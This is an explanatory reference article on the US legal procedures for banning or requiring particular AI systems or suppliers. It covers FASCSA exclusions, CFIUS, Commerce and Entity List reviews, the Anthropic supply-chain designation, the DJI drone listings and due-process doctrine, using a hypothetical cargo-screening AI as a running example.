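# How Governments Can Fairly and Credibly Ban or Require Particular AI Systems

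## What does it mean for a government to ban or require an AI system?

Most rules on artificial intelligence apply to a category, such as every system that screens job applicants. A smaller number of government decisions single out one product or company. An official decides that agencies, contractors or the public may not use a particular AI system, that its maker must supply it, or that someone must adopt it. Such a formal finding, with legal effects, is called a determination. Governments have made determinations about telecoms equipment and antivirus software for years, and have now begun to do so for AI models. The best-known case concerns Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, which the US Department of Defense declared a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026. No American company had received that label before, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes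 Effect* (2026), a note to government contractors from the law firm Mayer Brown.

A rule for a category applies to all competitors in it, and legislators or regulators usually debate it in public first. A determination singles out one supplier, sometimes based on evidence that no outsider can see. People deciding whether to believe it have little to judge by except the procedure behind it.

### How far an exclusion reaches

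An exclusion is an order that keeps an AI system or its supplier out of government use, contractors' work or the whole market. The narrowest version covers one agency's purchases. In the United States, the main source of this power is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), the second part of Congress's *SECURE Technology Act* (2018). Under section 4713, which FASCSA created, the head of an agency can exclude a supplier from a single purchase or a class of purchases to reduce supply-chain risk, roughly the risk that somebody sabotages or manipulates a product inside a government system. The Pentagon also has a separate power under section 3252 for systems used in intelligence, military command and weapons.

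Excluding a supplier from the whole federal government requires more officials to act. FASCSA set up a council of officials from seven agencies to recommend such orders. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national-security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The exclusion is government-wide only if all three issue orders. Congress also separated orders to stop buying a product from orders to remove copies that agencies already run. Removal is likely to be more disruptive with AI than with other products, because staff may have built months of work around one model.

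Sections 4713 and 3252 both extend to contractors. An agency can tell a contractor to exclude a particular supplier from a subcontract, and standard contract clauses pass that duty on to lower-level subcontractors. According to Mayer Brown, a contractor under the FASCSA clause must check a federal website for new orders at least every three months and report within three business days any use of an excluded product on the contract. The clauses cover only the government work, so a firm that must keep Claude out of its radar software can still use it in its payroll office. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in February 2026 that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, he exceeded that limit, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported him.

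The broadest kind of ban prohibits sales to everyone. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky faced progressively broader bans. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove its software, Congress then banned it across the federal government, and in 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited its sale to customers in the United States. The Commerce Department's power covers companies tied to foreign adversaries, so the government can't readily use it to take a domestic AI model off the market. A mistaken ban on all sales also does more harm than a mistaken narrower ban, because people with no connection to the government lose a product they may depend on.

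### Mandates

One kind of mandate requires a supplier to deliver an AI system whether or not it wants the business. Such an order can be mild (serve the government before other customers) or severe (drop the restrictions that every other customer accepts). The obvious American instrument is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry toward national defense. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that invoking the act would in theory have let the President compel the use of Claude on the government's own terms.

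The other kind of requirement applies to users. A minister can tell civil servants to use a particular model, or a regulator can tell banks to use a particular fraud detector. More often, governments require a capability and let users choose the product. For example, US rules require most long-haul truck drivers to have an electronic logging device but let them choose one from a federal list. Requiring a single product gives its maker a captive market and means that any flaw in it affects all those users at once.

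A ban seems to assume that a system is too dangerous to use, and a mandate that it is too valuable to do without. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both in one meeting. The two can be consistent, since an unreliable supplier matters most to a customer who badly needs the product, but an official who proposes both should explain why both are justified.

### Dangerous system, untrustworthy supplier, unsuitable terms

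Suppose a federal agency called the Harbor Service uses Lantern, an AI system made by a small company named Tidewell, to read cargo manifests and pick containers for inspection. The Harbor Service might have any of three complaints.

Lantern might behave dangerously, for example by approving containers of fireworks that a shipper has described as toys. This is a finding about the system, which engineers can check by running old manifests through Lantern again. The result doesn't depend on who owns Tidewell, and a rival product that makes the same mistake deserves the same treatment.

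Or Tidewell might be untrustworthy. Perhaps its new part-owner also controls a shipping line that police suspect of smuggling. Even if Lantern passed every test today, the agency would still worry about what the company might slip into the next update. The relevant evidence is instead Tidewell's ownership, its past conduct, intelligence reports, and whether it has the technical access to do what the agency fears. FASCSA does not let an agency exclude a supplier solely because it is foreign-owned, so the agency needs a more specific reason.

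The license terms might also be unsuitable. Tidewell's license forbids customers to use Lantern to select crew members for questioning, which is what the Harbor Service wants to do. Nobody has to investigate, because both sides can read the clause.

Officials and judges easily shift between reasons that concern the technology, the supplier and the supplier's terms, especially with AI, because nobody fully understands how a large model reaches its answers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in Anthropic's case. That is a good reason for caution about every large model, so it cannot justify singling out one company without a further reason specific to the supplier or its terms.

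Whether a vendor's unwelcome contract terms can themselves amount to a supply-chain risk is now in dispute. Section 3252 is about an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. Section 4713 is worded more loosely, with the phrases "any person" and "otherwise manipulate". In September 2026, two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, read it to cover restrictions that a vendor openly imposes. For them the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association.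 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a serious point for the government's side, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. If a system refuses to work in the middle of an operation, it hardly matters to the commander whether sabotage or a license restriction caused the refusal. But unlike a hidden defect, unsuitable terms are visible to the Harbor Service if it reads Tidewell's license before signing, and it can then buy something else. This is harder when no comparable product exists, or when Lantern arrives inside a contractor's larger system and the agency never saw the license.

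### Choosing another vendor

Lin treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor as beyond dispute, though she ruled against the Pentagon on nearly everything else. If the Harbor Service lets its Lantern contract lapse, Tidewell loses a customer it had no right to keep, and other customers learn nothing about whether Lantern is safe. The Yale Journal on Regulation's blog contrasts this kind of ordinary wind-down with what the Pentagon did.

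When a government officially labels a product dangerous, other agencies shun it, contractors drop it to protect their own contracts, and a private port in another state may well do the same. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine in American constitutional law, the government owes a fair procedure when it damages somebody's reputation and also takes away a legal right or status. The Supreme Court applied the idea in 1971 to a law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and barred shops from selling them liquor. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied it to Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". A firm has no right to a government contract, but it does have a right to be considered alongside everyone else, and the listing took that right from Hesai.

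Judges decide how much procedure the government owes by using a balancing test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the affected person's interest, the chance that the current procedure produces a mistake that a better one would prevent, and the government's interest in keeping the current procedure, including the burden of adding to it. The government can postpone the hearing when the matter is truly urgent. For example, officials can freeze a terrorist group's money without warning the group first, because the group would otherwise move it.

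Quietly refusing to deal with a company takes an official much less effort than labeling it. The Harbor Service could just never call Tidewell back. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted, the Pentagon could have enforced Hegseth's announcement by silently declining to hire contractors who ignored it. Strict procedures for labels don't prevent such quiet refusals and may even encourage them.

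### The steps of a review

Suppose the Harbor Service decides on a formal exclusion. It gives Tidewell notice by writing that Lantern has passed 212 containers from one shipping line without flagging any since an update on March 3, and that the Service proposes to ban the product. If the Service cited only "security concerns", Tidewell would know that it was in trouble but would have no specific claim to answer.

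Section 4713 gives a company 30 days to submit a rebuttal. In its rebuttal, Tidewell includes logs showing that the shipping line redesigned its form in March, which causes Lantern to read the weight column as blank. Tidewell also proposes mitigation, meaning a measure short of exclusion. It offers to repair Lantern and to have that line's containers inspected by hand until the agency has tested the repair.

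The administrative record is the set of documents the deciding official relied on, here the engineers' memo, their test results and Tidewell's logs. A justification written after the decision was not one of the reasons for it, even if it sounds sensible. If the Harbor Service goes ahead with the ban, Tidewell can ask for judicial review. The judges will consider whether the agency had the legal power, followed the required steps and had support in the record, rather than run manifests through Lantern themselves. If the official had the logs but never dealt with the redesigned form, the judges could well overturn the ban.

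Now suppose the official did consider the logs and concluded that the blank column explains most of the 212 cases but not the last forty. A judge might find Tidewell more persuasive and still uphold the ban because the agency's reading is reasonable. This is called deference, and courts give more of it on national security, where the executive has the intelligence and the expertise. But deference protects an insincere judgment about as well as an honest one, provided the paperwork is in order.

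Capture means that an interested party steers the review. Perhaps the engineers got their test manifests from Tidewell's main competitor, or the Harbor Service's own software office wants the budget to build a replacement. This can happen without anyone lying, because whoever chooses the tests largely determines the result. Politicization means using a review to reward or punish someone for reasons unrelated to the risk. Suppose Tidewell's founder attacks the head of the Harbor Service in a newspaper, and the ban follows within the week. Lantern may really have the fault, but the ban is revealed as political when three other products with the same fault stay in use.

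### Five tests

The rest of this reference judges procedures by five tests:

- Accuracy. Does the procedure catch the systems that pose the risk, and leave the others alone?
- Fairness to those affected. Can the supplier, and the customers who rely on it, learn the case against the system and answer it before they suffer the harm?
- Resistance to misuse. Would the result be the same if the founder were the minister's friend, or if a competitor had stayed out of it?
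- Speed. How long does a dangerous system keep running while officials deliberate?
- Protection of secrets. Can officials use intelligence without exposing its source, and can the company hand over technical details without losing them to rivals?

Some of these support each other. Giving Tidewell notice is fair and also corrects the agency's mistake about the form. Lin found that the Pentagon's assessment of Anthropic rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that the company could easily have cleared up.

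But notice takes time, and it also warns the guilty. If Tidewell's part-owner really is a smuggler, giving the company 30 days to reply leaves containers unopened for that much longer. As a compromise, Congress included an exception in section 4713 that lets an agency head act first in urgent cases and hear the company afterward.

Secrecy tends to make decisions less accurate and less fair. In a FASCSA case, the government shows classified evidence only to the judges, so if an informer who works for a competitor has accused Tidewell, the company cannot point out the connection. The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* (Section 3252) allows more secrecy. The Secretary may withhold the grounds for an exclusion, and that action then cannot be reviewed in a bid protest or in any federal court. However, confidentiality sometimes helps the company. FASCSA requires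 agencies to keep a notice private until they decide, so that a suspicion they end up dropping does not ruin the firm.

Requiring fewer officials to approve a decision makes it faster, but it also makes misuse easier because fewer people can refuse. Until December 2024, a Secretary who wanted to use section 3252 needed a joint recommendation from two senior Pentagon officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress then replaced that requirement with a duty to consult "procurement or other relevant officials".

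The evidence a government needs depends on how widely the measure applies. A one-month halt to Lantern at a single agency needs little evidence because the agency can easily undo it, but a ban across the whole market needs more. This suggests using a quick temporary measure, with a full hearing soon after. Section 4713's urgent route comes close to this, but Congress set no date for the later notice to the company, requiring it only "as soon as practicable" after the agency has dealt with the emergency.

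## Who gathers the evidence and who decides in existing US security reviews?

In the Lantern example, the Harbor Service's own engineers found the fault, its officials proposed the ban, and its chief would have signed the order. Several American procedures divide that work among departments, so that an agency with a grudge or a mistaken theory has to persuade somebody who doesn't share it. Others leave all of it to one department. Congress and successive presidents wrote most of these rules with foreign investors, telecoms gear and ordinary software in mind, but an official who wants to exclude an AI system today has to use the same rules.

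### Reviews of foreign deals and telecoms licenses

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and some smaller foreign investments in them. The Treasury chairs it. The other voting members are the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. A CFIUS review could stop a foreign shipping line from buying into Tidewell, the maker of Lantern, but the committee has no power over products themselves.

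Most cases start when the buyer and seller file with the committee. They must file for some deals, mainly those involving sensitive technology or a foreign government's money, and the committee can open a case on a deal nobody reported. The Treasury then names one or more departments to lead the work. Separately, the Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to analyze the threat. The Director sits on the committee without a vote, and Congress barred the Director from any policy role beyond supplying that analysis, so the people who assess the foreign buyer don't also decide how to respond.

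The committee's own analysis has three parts: threat, vulnerability and consequence. CFIUS defines threat as "a function of the intent and capability of a foreign person" to harm national security. Vulnerability is how much the nature of the American business exposes the country to harm, and consequence is what could reasonably follow if the foreign party exploited that weakness. For Tidewell, threat depends on whether the shipping line wants to tamper with Lantern and has the skill to do it. Vulnerability depends on whether a part-owner could get at Lantern's updates, and consequence depends on what might then pass through the ports unopened. A hostile investor in a garden furniture company would raise concerns about threat but not about vulnerability or consequence. Splitting the analysis this way makes it harder for officials to decide a case on one alarming fact about the buyer.

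The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-based analysis* requires the committee to have "credible evidence demonstrating the risk" before it suspends a deal, imposes conditions or refers the matter to the President. The committee must also analyze the risk before it enters a mitigation agreement, in which a company promises to reduce that risk, as CFIUS notes in its description of the framework.

The first review lasts up to 45 days. An investigation can add another 45, and a single member who believes that a threat remains can force the committee to open one. In extraordinary circumstances, the committee gets 15 more days. The process can also run past these limits, because companies often withdraw a filing that is running out of time and resubmit it, which restarts the review period. Only the President can prohibit a deal, and has 15 days to do so after receiving the case. The committee often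 offers mitigation first, but it may send a case straight to the President with a recommendation to prohibit the deal.

CFIUS works by consensus, and a deadlock also goes to the President. In December 2024, its members could not agree on whether Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel threatened national security. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it with conditions later that year.

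A smaller committee, usually called Team Telecom, advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the independent agency that licenses telecoms companies. President Trump gave it a formal structure in Executive Order 13913 in 2020. When a company with significant foreign ownership applies to run an international phone service or land an undersea cable, the FCC generally refers the application to three officials: the Attorney General, who chairs the committee, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security. The Director of National Intelligence again writes the threat assessment. The committee has 120 days for its initial review and another 90 for a second review if needed. But the first period begins only when the chair considers the applicant's answers complete, so further questions can delay the start.

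The three members try to reach consensus and, if they can't, decide by majority vote. They can advise the FCC to grant the license, refuse it, or grant it on conditions, such as keeping customer records in the United States. The FCC then makes the decision, which in principle separates investigating from deciding more clearly than CFIUS does. But the FCC has long deferred to the executive branch on national security, so outsiders shouldn't treat its decision as a second investigation.

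### The Commerce Department's two powers

The Commerce Department's rules on foreign information technology are the closest of these procedures to a general power over AI products. They are based on President Trump's 2019 Executive Order 13873 and cover hardware, software and services from companies that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct. Commerce counts China and Russia among the adversaries. The Secretary can open a case on the department's own initiative, at another agency's request or after a tip from a private party.

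An office in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collects the facts and can demand documents. The executive order also requires the Director of National Intelligence to assess threats from foreign technology on an ongoing basis, and the Department of Homeland Security to keep identifying the products whose weaknesses would do the most damage. These assessments are general, and nobody has to write a new one about the particular company under review.

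If the risk looks "undue or unacceptable", Commerce consults other departments and issues an initial determination. The company has 30 days to respond. Commerce then consults again and must seek consensus. If another agency head still objects, the Secretary must take the disagreement to the President before issuing a final determination. Commerce has 180 days to reach a final decision, unless the Secretary extends the deadline in writing. It can prohibit the product, allow it, or allow it with conditions. Commerce used this procedure to ban Kaspersky's software in 2024.

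Americans need a license to export specified goods and technology to anyone on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in January 2025. The listing made it harder for Zhipu to get American technology but did not stop anyone in the United States from using its models.

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the list. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. Any member can propose a company, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific and articulable facts, that the company is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. The committee has no duty to look for a milder measure first.

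It takes a majority vote to add a company to the list and a unanimous vote to remove one. A member who loses can appeal to more senior committees and eventually to the President, but as long as the vote stands, one department can keep a company listed against the wishes of all the others. Removal is harder because nobody can recall a chip that has left the country, so a mistaken removal may do lasting harm, while a mistaken listing stops sales that the parties can resume later. But the rule also means that a company can stay on the list long after most of the committee has stopped believing the case against it.

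### The Federal Acquisition Security Council

Congress created the Federal Acquisition Security Council to review suppliers whose products sit inside government systems, so it is the interagency review body that best fits an AI model used by agencies. The U.S. Code's *Public Contracts* lists its seven member agencies: the Office of Management and Budget (which provides the chair), the General Services Administration, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce. Some of their component bodies also take part, including the National Security Agency, the FBI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The council must meet at least quarterly, and each agency's lead representative must have expertise in supply-chain risk, government purchasing or information technology.

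Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Regulations*, a case can begin when a council member refers it, when the head of any agency requests it in writing, or when the council acts on information from anyone it finds credible. An agency that has a reasonable basis to conclude that a product carries a substantial supply-chain risk must send what it knows to the council through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The council may set up a task force of technical experts to help with the analysis.

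The regulation lists many factors for the council to consider, including the product's access to data and systems, the supplier's ties to foreign governments, whether the product sends data abroad, how far the risk can be mitigated, and how credible the information is. The council could consider an evaluation of an AI model's behavior under "functionality and features", but the regulation doesn't require it to run one. It must conduct "appropriate due diligence", which may consist of reviewing whatever information it considers appropriate and judging whether that information is reliable.

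The Federal Acquisition Security Council's due-diligence provision offers little protection against bad tips. *FASC Issues Final Rule on Securing Information and Communications Technology Supply Chains* reports that when the council wrote the regulation, it declined to add measures to discourage companies from using false information to sabotage a competitor, and pointed to that provision instead.

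The council has less discretion when it wants to recommend an exclusion. The U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities* requires it to identify the supplier or product, define the scope of the order, summarize any risk assessment, and explain why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The regulation adds that the summary must include "significant conflicting or contrary information, if any". For a skeptical reader, this may be the most valuable requirement in the procedure, because without it an official might never learn that half the analysts disagreed. Where practicable, the council also describes what the supplier could do to get the recommendation withdrawn, but it alone decides whether to provide that description.

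The supplier gets a notice and has 30 days to reply. The reply goes to both the council, which can withdraw the recommendation, and the three officials who can issue orders for their own parts of the government. The officials must review every order at least once a year, and they can narrow an order but not broaden it. An agency that can't do without the product can ask for an exception by giving a compelling reason and describing any other precautions it would take.

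Neither the statute nor the regulation sets a voting rule for the council or a deadline for its recommendation. The three officials have no deadline either. An outsider who reads that the council recommended an exclusion can't tell whether all seven agencies agreed or how long the work took.

### Powers held by one department

Section 4713 requires much of the same paperwork as the council's process but doesn't involve the other departments. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, the process starts with the chief acquisition officer and chief information officer of the agency that wants the exclusion. They must jointly recommend the exclusion and find a significant supply-chain risk. They must also review any risk assessment that the council's information-sharing agency makes available, but they don't have to commission one if there isn't one.

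After the supplier's 30-day period ends, the agency head consults the agency's chief information security officer and makes a written determination. The determination must identify the purchases it covers and state that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency head then sends congressional committees the joint recommendation, a summary of any risk assessment, and an explanation of which less intrusive measures the agency considered and why it rejected them.

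Ordinary cases have no deadline for any of this. An agency head who invokes the urgent route must act within 60 days of the determination and tell Congress within seven days of acting. Agency heads can delegate the power only to very senior officials and must review their determinations every year. The power expires at the end of 2033.

These are real constraints, and the required finding on less intrusive measures is stricter than anything in the CFIUS or Entity List rules. But the officials who make the joint recommendation and the security officer who advises on the decision all work for the person who makes it. If the head of the Harbor Service has already announced that Lantern must go, the chief information officer would need courage to refuse to sign.

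Congress loosened the requirements of Section 3252 in December 2024. The Secretary of Defense now only has to consult other officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force have the same power.

Congress has written similar powers for other parts of the government, and the requirements for using them vary for no obvious reason. The Secretary of Energy needs a risk assessment that demonstrates a significant supply-chain risk. The intelligence agencies by law need only "any appropriate consultation" with officials of the same agency, followed by a written finding. A company that sold the same AI model to both could face different standards of evidence.

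The Pentagon needs no outside agreement to put a company on its list of Chinese military companies. Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021 requires the Secretary of Defense to publish an annual list of companies operating in the United States that the Secretary determines are Chinese military companies. The grounds include ties to the Chinese armed forces and contributions to China's defense industry. The Secretary may consult other departments but doesn't have to, and has no duty to consider mitigation. The Pentagon cannot contract with companies on the list, and from 2027 it also cannot buy their products through third parties.

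The published reasons for a listing can be very thin. DJI, the world's largest drone maker, is one of the listed companies. In August 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington sent DJI's case back to a lower court, noting that there was "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief that the company contributes to China's defense industry (Godoy and Freifeld 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). The Pentagon may have good reasons in classified files, but readers of the public list can't tell whether it does.

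### The Covered List and DJI's missing audit

DJI is also on a second list, the FCC's Covered List, and how it got there shows what can happen when one body must act on another's finding. The list names communications equipment and services that pose an "unacceptable risk" to national security or to the safety of Americans. New equipment on the list cannot get the FCC authorization it needs for sale in the United States, and telecoms companies cannot spend certain federal subsidies on it.

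The FCC lists products as security threats based solely on findings made elsewhere, as the U.S. Code's *Telecommunications* requires, and does not investigate the threats itself. A finding can come from an interagency body with security expertise, such as the Federal Acquisition Security Council, from Commerce under its foreign-technology power, or from a national security agency. Congress supplied another basis by naming certain Chinese manufacturers in a 2018 law. If a finding no longer stands, the FCC must remove the product unless another finding supports the listing. The FCC reads the law as giving it no discretion over whether to list or remove a product.

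A finding can therefore have effects beyond the powers of the body that made it. The council can recommend only that the government stop buying a product, but its finding that a piece of communications equipment poses an unacceptable risk can also bar new models from the American market. No one has to ask for more evidence before that wider ban, and the FCC does not have to hear from the public. When it proposed to list certain connected-vehicle equipment, the FCC (2025) allowed 15 days for comment and said it had never done so before.

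In December 2024 Congress passed section 1709 of the annual defense act, which covered two Chinese drone makers, DJI and Autel. It required "an appropriate national security agency" to determine within a year whether the companies' communications and video equipment posed an unacceptable risk. The qualifying agencies were Homeland Security, the Pentagon, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency and the FBI. If none of them made a determination by December 23, 2025, the FCC had to list the equipment anyway.

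DJI asked for the audit. On December 1 it wrote to the heads of all five agencies, but with 13 days left none of them had started, according to DroneXL (2025), a drone news site. The agencies had little reason to hurry. If they did nothing, DJI would be banned and they would face no penalty. An agency that cleared DJI would have to send Congress a report, and all the other agencies would then have 180 days to review its conclusion. A finding that DJI was dangerous required no such review and led to a listing within 30 days. The default ban therefore put pressure only on DJI, which had no power to carry out the audit.

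The default never took effect, because the government made a much broader finding first. On December 21, two days before the deadline, an interagency body convened by the White House determined that all foreign-made drones, and all their critical components, posed an unacceptable risk. The finding included the equipment that section 1709 describes. The next day, the FCC added everything to the Covered List in *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025). The Pentagon or Homeland Security can still clear a particular drone or class of drones.

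Section 1709 calls for a security agency, rather than an interagency body, to make the determination. The FCC considered this requirement met because "several appropriate national security agencies concurred", but its notice doesn't identify them. The published determination draws on executive orders, official security guidance, a congressional hearing and press reports. It doesn't describe any examination of a DJI drone, and refers to DJI only by citing section 1709. Much of its argument concerns the need for an American drone industry, which is a reason to keep out foreign products whether or not they are safe.

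Its security argument is stronger. Foreign laws can compel a manufacturer to hand over data or to use a software update to change how its drones behave. Tests of the current version can't rule that out, just as they can't show what Tidewell's next update will do, so on this view the audit DJI wanted could never have settled the question. But that worry depends on which foreign government is involved, and the determination treats a drone from a close ally the same as one from China, subject to later exceptions.

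DJI asked the FCC to reconsider the listing and went to court in February 2026. In its *Petition for Review* (2026), the company argues that the FCC exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment. The petition may be premature, because a bureau of the FCC made the listing and courts usually wait for a decision by the full commission, which has no particular obligation to make one (*FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*). A listing on its own blocks only new authorizations, but in August 2026 the FCC proposed banning DJI drones with laser mapping, thermal cameras or spraying systems even if it had already approved them (Popa 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*).

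### How often agencies have used the procurement powers

CFIUS handles roughly 300 filings a year. By contrast, the first public order under FASCSA came almost seven years after Congress passed the law. The Director of National Intelligence issued the order, which excluded Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells cybersecurity and data-protection software, and its subsidiaries and affiliates. The order covers the intelligence agencies and the systems that handle their most sensitive information. It requires the removal of existing Acronis products and bars new purchases.

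The order took effect on July 11, 2025 and has no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The Director's office did not publish it until September 15, and the General Services Administration announced its own removal of Acronis products on September 18, according to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025). Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) reports that contractors may not supply Acronis products under new or modified contracts with the agencies the order covers, or with any others that have chosen to adopt it. One official's order can therefore apply beyond that official's agencies without the other two officials signing it.

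Although this is the most elaborate procurement review in the American system, the public order gives only Acronis's name and a date. The National Law Review notes that it gives no reason for the exclusion. The council's recommendation should contain a summary of the risk, any significant contrary evidence and a discussion of milder measures, but the public has seen none of it. Acronis may have received a fuller explanation.

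Agencies may have acted more than once, even though only one order has been published. They report their section 4713 actions to Congress each year, and the three officials can choose whether to publish a FASCSA order. Sections 3252 and 4713 drew little public attention before the Pentagon used both against Anthropic in March 2026. The process also started slowly because the council didn't finish its regulation until August 2021, and the standard contract clauses that bind contractors arrived only in December 2023. Even so, an agency that dislikes a supplier can usually buy something else, and that is probably much of the reason so few actions are known.

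### What a second agency's consent adds

| Procedure | Trigger | Fact-finder | Decider | Deadline | Duty to consider mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS | Companies file, or the committee opens a case | Lead departments; Director of National Intelligence on threat | Committee clears or sets conditions; only the President prohibits | 45 days, then usually 45 more; 15 for the President | No, but common |
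| Team Telecom | FCC refers a license application | Justice, Defense and Homeland Security; Director of National Intelligence on threat | Committee recommends; FCC decides | 120 days, then 90 more, once answers are complete | No, but conditions are an option |
| Commerce technology rules | Commerce's initiative, agency referral or private tip | Commerce | Secretary of Commerce, after going to the President if agency heads disagree | 180 days, extendable | No, but conditions are an option |
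| Entity List | A member agency's proposal | Member agencies | Committee: majority to add, unanimity to remove | Vote normally within 30 days | No |
| Federal Acquisition Security Council | Member referral, agency request or credible information | Council and its member agencies | Homeland Security, Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, each for their own area | None | Yes: must discuss less intrusive measures |
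| Section 4713 | Joint recommendation by two officials of the agency | The same agency | Agency head | None; 60 days to act on the urgent route | Yes: written finding |
| Section 3252 | The Pentagon's own initiative | The Pentagon | Secretary of Defense or a service secretary | None | Yes: written finding |
| Section 1260H | Duty to publish a list | The Pentagon | Secretary of Defense | Every year | No |
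| Covered List | Another body's finding | The other body | FCC, without discretion | None in general; 30 days under section 1709 | No |

A second agency helps most when it knows something the first does not. The Harbor Service may think Lantern has been sabotaged, while engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology recognize a common failure in reading forms. A second agency also helps when it has no stake in the outcome. The Department of Energy, for example, gains nothing if the Harbor Service's software office wins the budget to replace Lantern. But if both agencies read the same intelligence report and neither runs a test, the second agency's approval gives the decision more senior backing but no new evidence.

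A second agency's influence depends largely on whether it can refuse. A dissenting department on the Entity List committee loses the vote on an addition, but in a Commerce case it can force the question up to the President. Section 1260H only requires the Secretary to consult other departments, so the Secretary can ignore their advice.

No arrangement of departments can make a review independent of the President, who can dismiss the heads of nearly all of them. An interagency body supported the drone determination, but the White House convened that body, and its conclusions followed the President's published policy on drone manufacturing. Agreement among several departments is good evidence that one agency isn't pursuing a private feud, but it is much weaker evidence when the President has already made a preference known.

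A court may also not see all the disagreement behind a decision. The council's regulation keeps material from member agencies out of the administrative record unless the deciding official relied on it. If Commerce's engineers wrote a memo explaining why the case against Lantern is wrong, a judge might learn of it only through the summary of contrary evidence that the council has to attach.

The government has a fair case for letting a single department decide. The agency that runs a system usually understands it best, and a commander who suspects that software is leaking troop positions shouldn't need the Energy Department's permission to switch it off. Committees are slow, and when seven agencies share a decision, nobody has to answer for it. The case is strongest when an order covers only the agency's own network, and it weakens as the order binds people who had no part in the decision.

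## What warning, answer and court review does the company get?

The company under review has no seat on any of these committees. Some statutes give it the right to hear the case against it and reply. Where a statute gives no such right, judges have had to work out what the Constitution requires. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law", and corporations count as persons for this purpose. A company that challenges the procedure must show that it lost something the amendment protects before a judge will consider how much warning it should have had.

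### The constitutional minimum

The *Mathews v. Eldridge* test weighs a person's loss, the risk of a mistake and the government's burden. It comes from a dispute over disability benefits, in which officials stopped George Eldridge's payments without an oral hearing. The Supreme Court sided with the officials, largely because Eldridge could already see the evidence and answer it in writing, and would get back pay if he won later.

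In Tidewell's case, the company could lose its sales and reputation. A written reply would have taken a few weeks and revealed the redesigned form. A full trial with witnesses would take much longer and might add little.

A company can easily show a protected loss when the government seizes its property, but has more difficulty when the government damages its reputation. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that police had not violated due process by circulating a flyer that named a man as an active shoplifter. The flyer took away no legal right, unlike the posting in a 1971 case that stopped a Wisconsin woman from buying liquor. A company must therefore show more than damage to its reputation, a requirement known as "stigma-plus." The D.C. Circuit accepts proof either that the government automatically shut the company out of some category of contracts or that the stigma is so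 severe that the company can barely carry on its trade.

The rules for blacklisted companies grew out of a case about an Iranian opposition group. The State Department designated the People's Mojahedin a foreign terrorist organization in 1997 and added the National Council of Resistance of Iran as an alias two years later. The designation froze the group's American bank accounts and made it a crime to give it material support. Officials compiled the file without telling either organization. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process. Before making a designation final, the Secretary of State must normally tell the organization about the tentative decision, show it the unclassified material she means to rely on, and let it respond at least in writing.

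The Secretary had argued that mistakes were unlikely because she had to consult the Attorney General and the Treasury and notify congressional leaders. The D.C. Circuit accepted that several people may decide better than one, but said that the officials all served the same President and that notifying Congress did not help the accused. On that reasoning, interagency review cannot replace a rebuttal from the company.

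The Council won partly because it had an office in Washington's National Press Building and claimed to have a small bank account. Two years earlier, the same court had ruled against the People's Mojahedin because a foreign entity with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. An AI developer that only publishes its models from abroad might also lack those rights, even if many Americans download the models.

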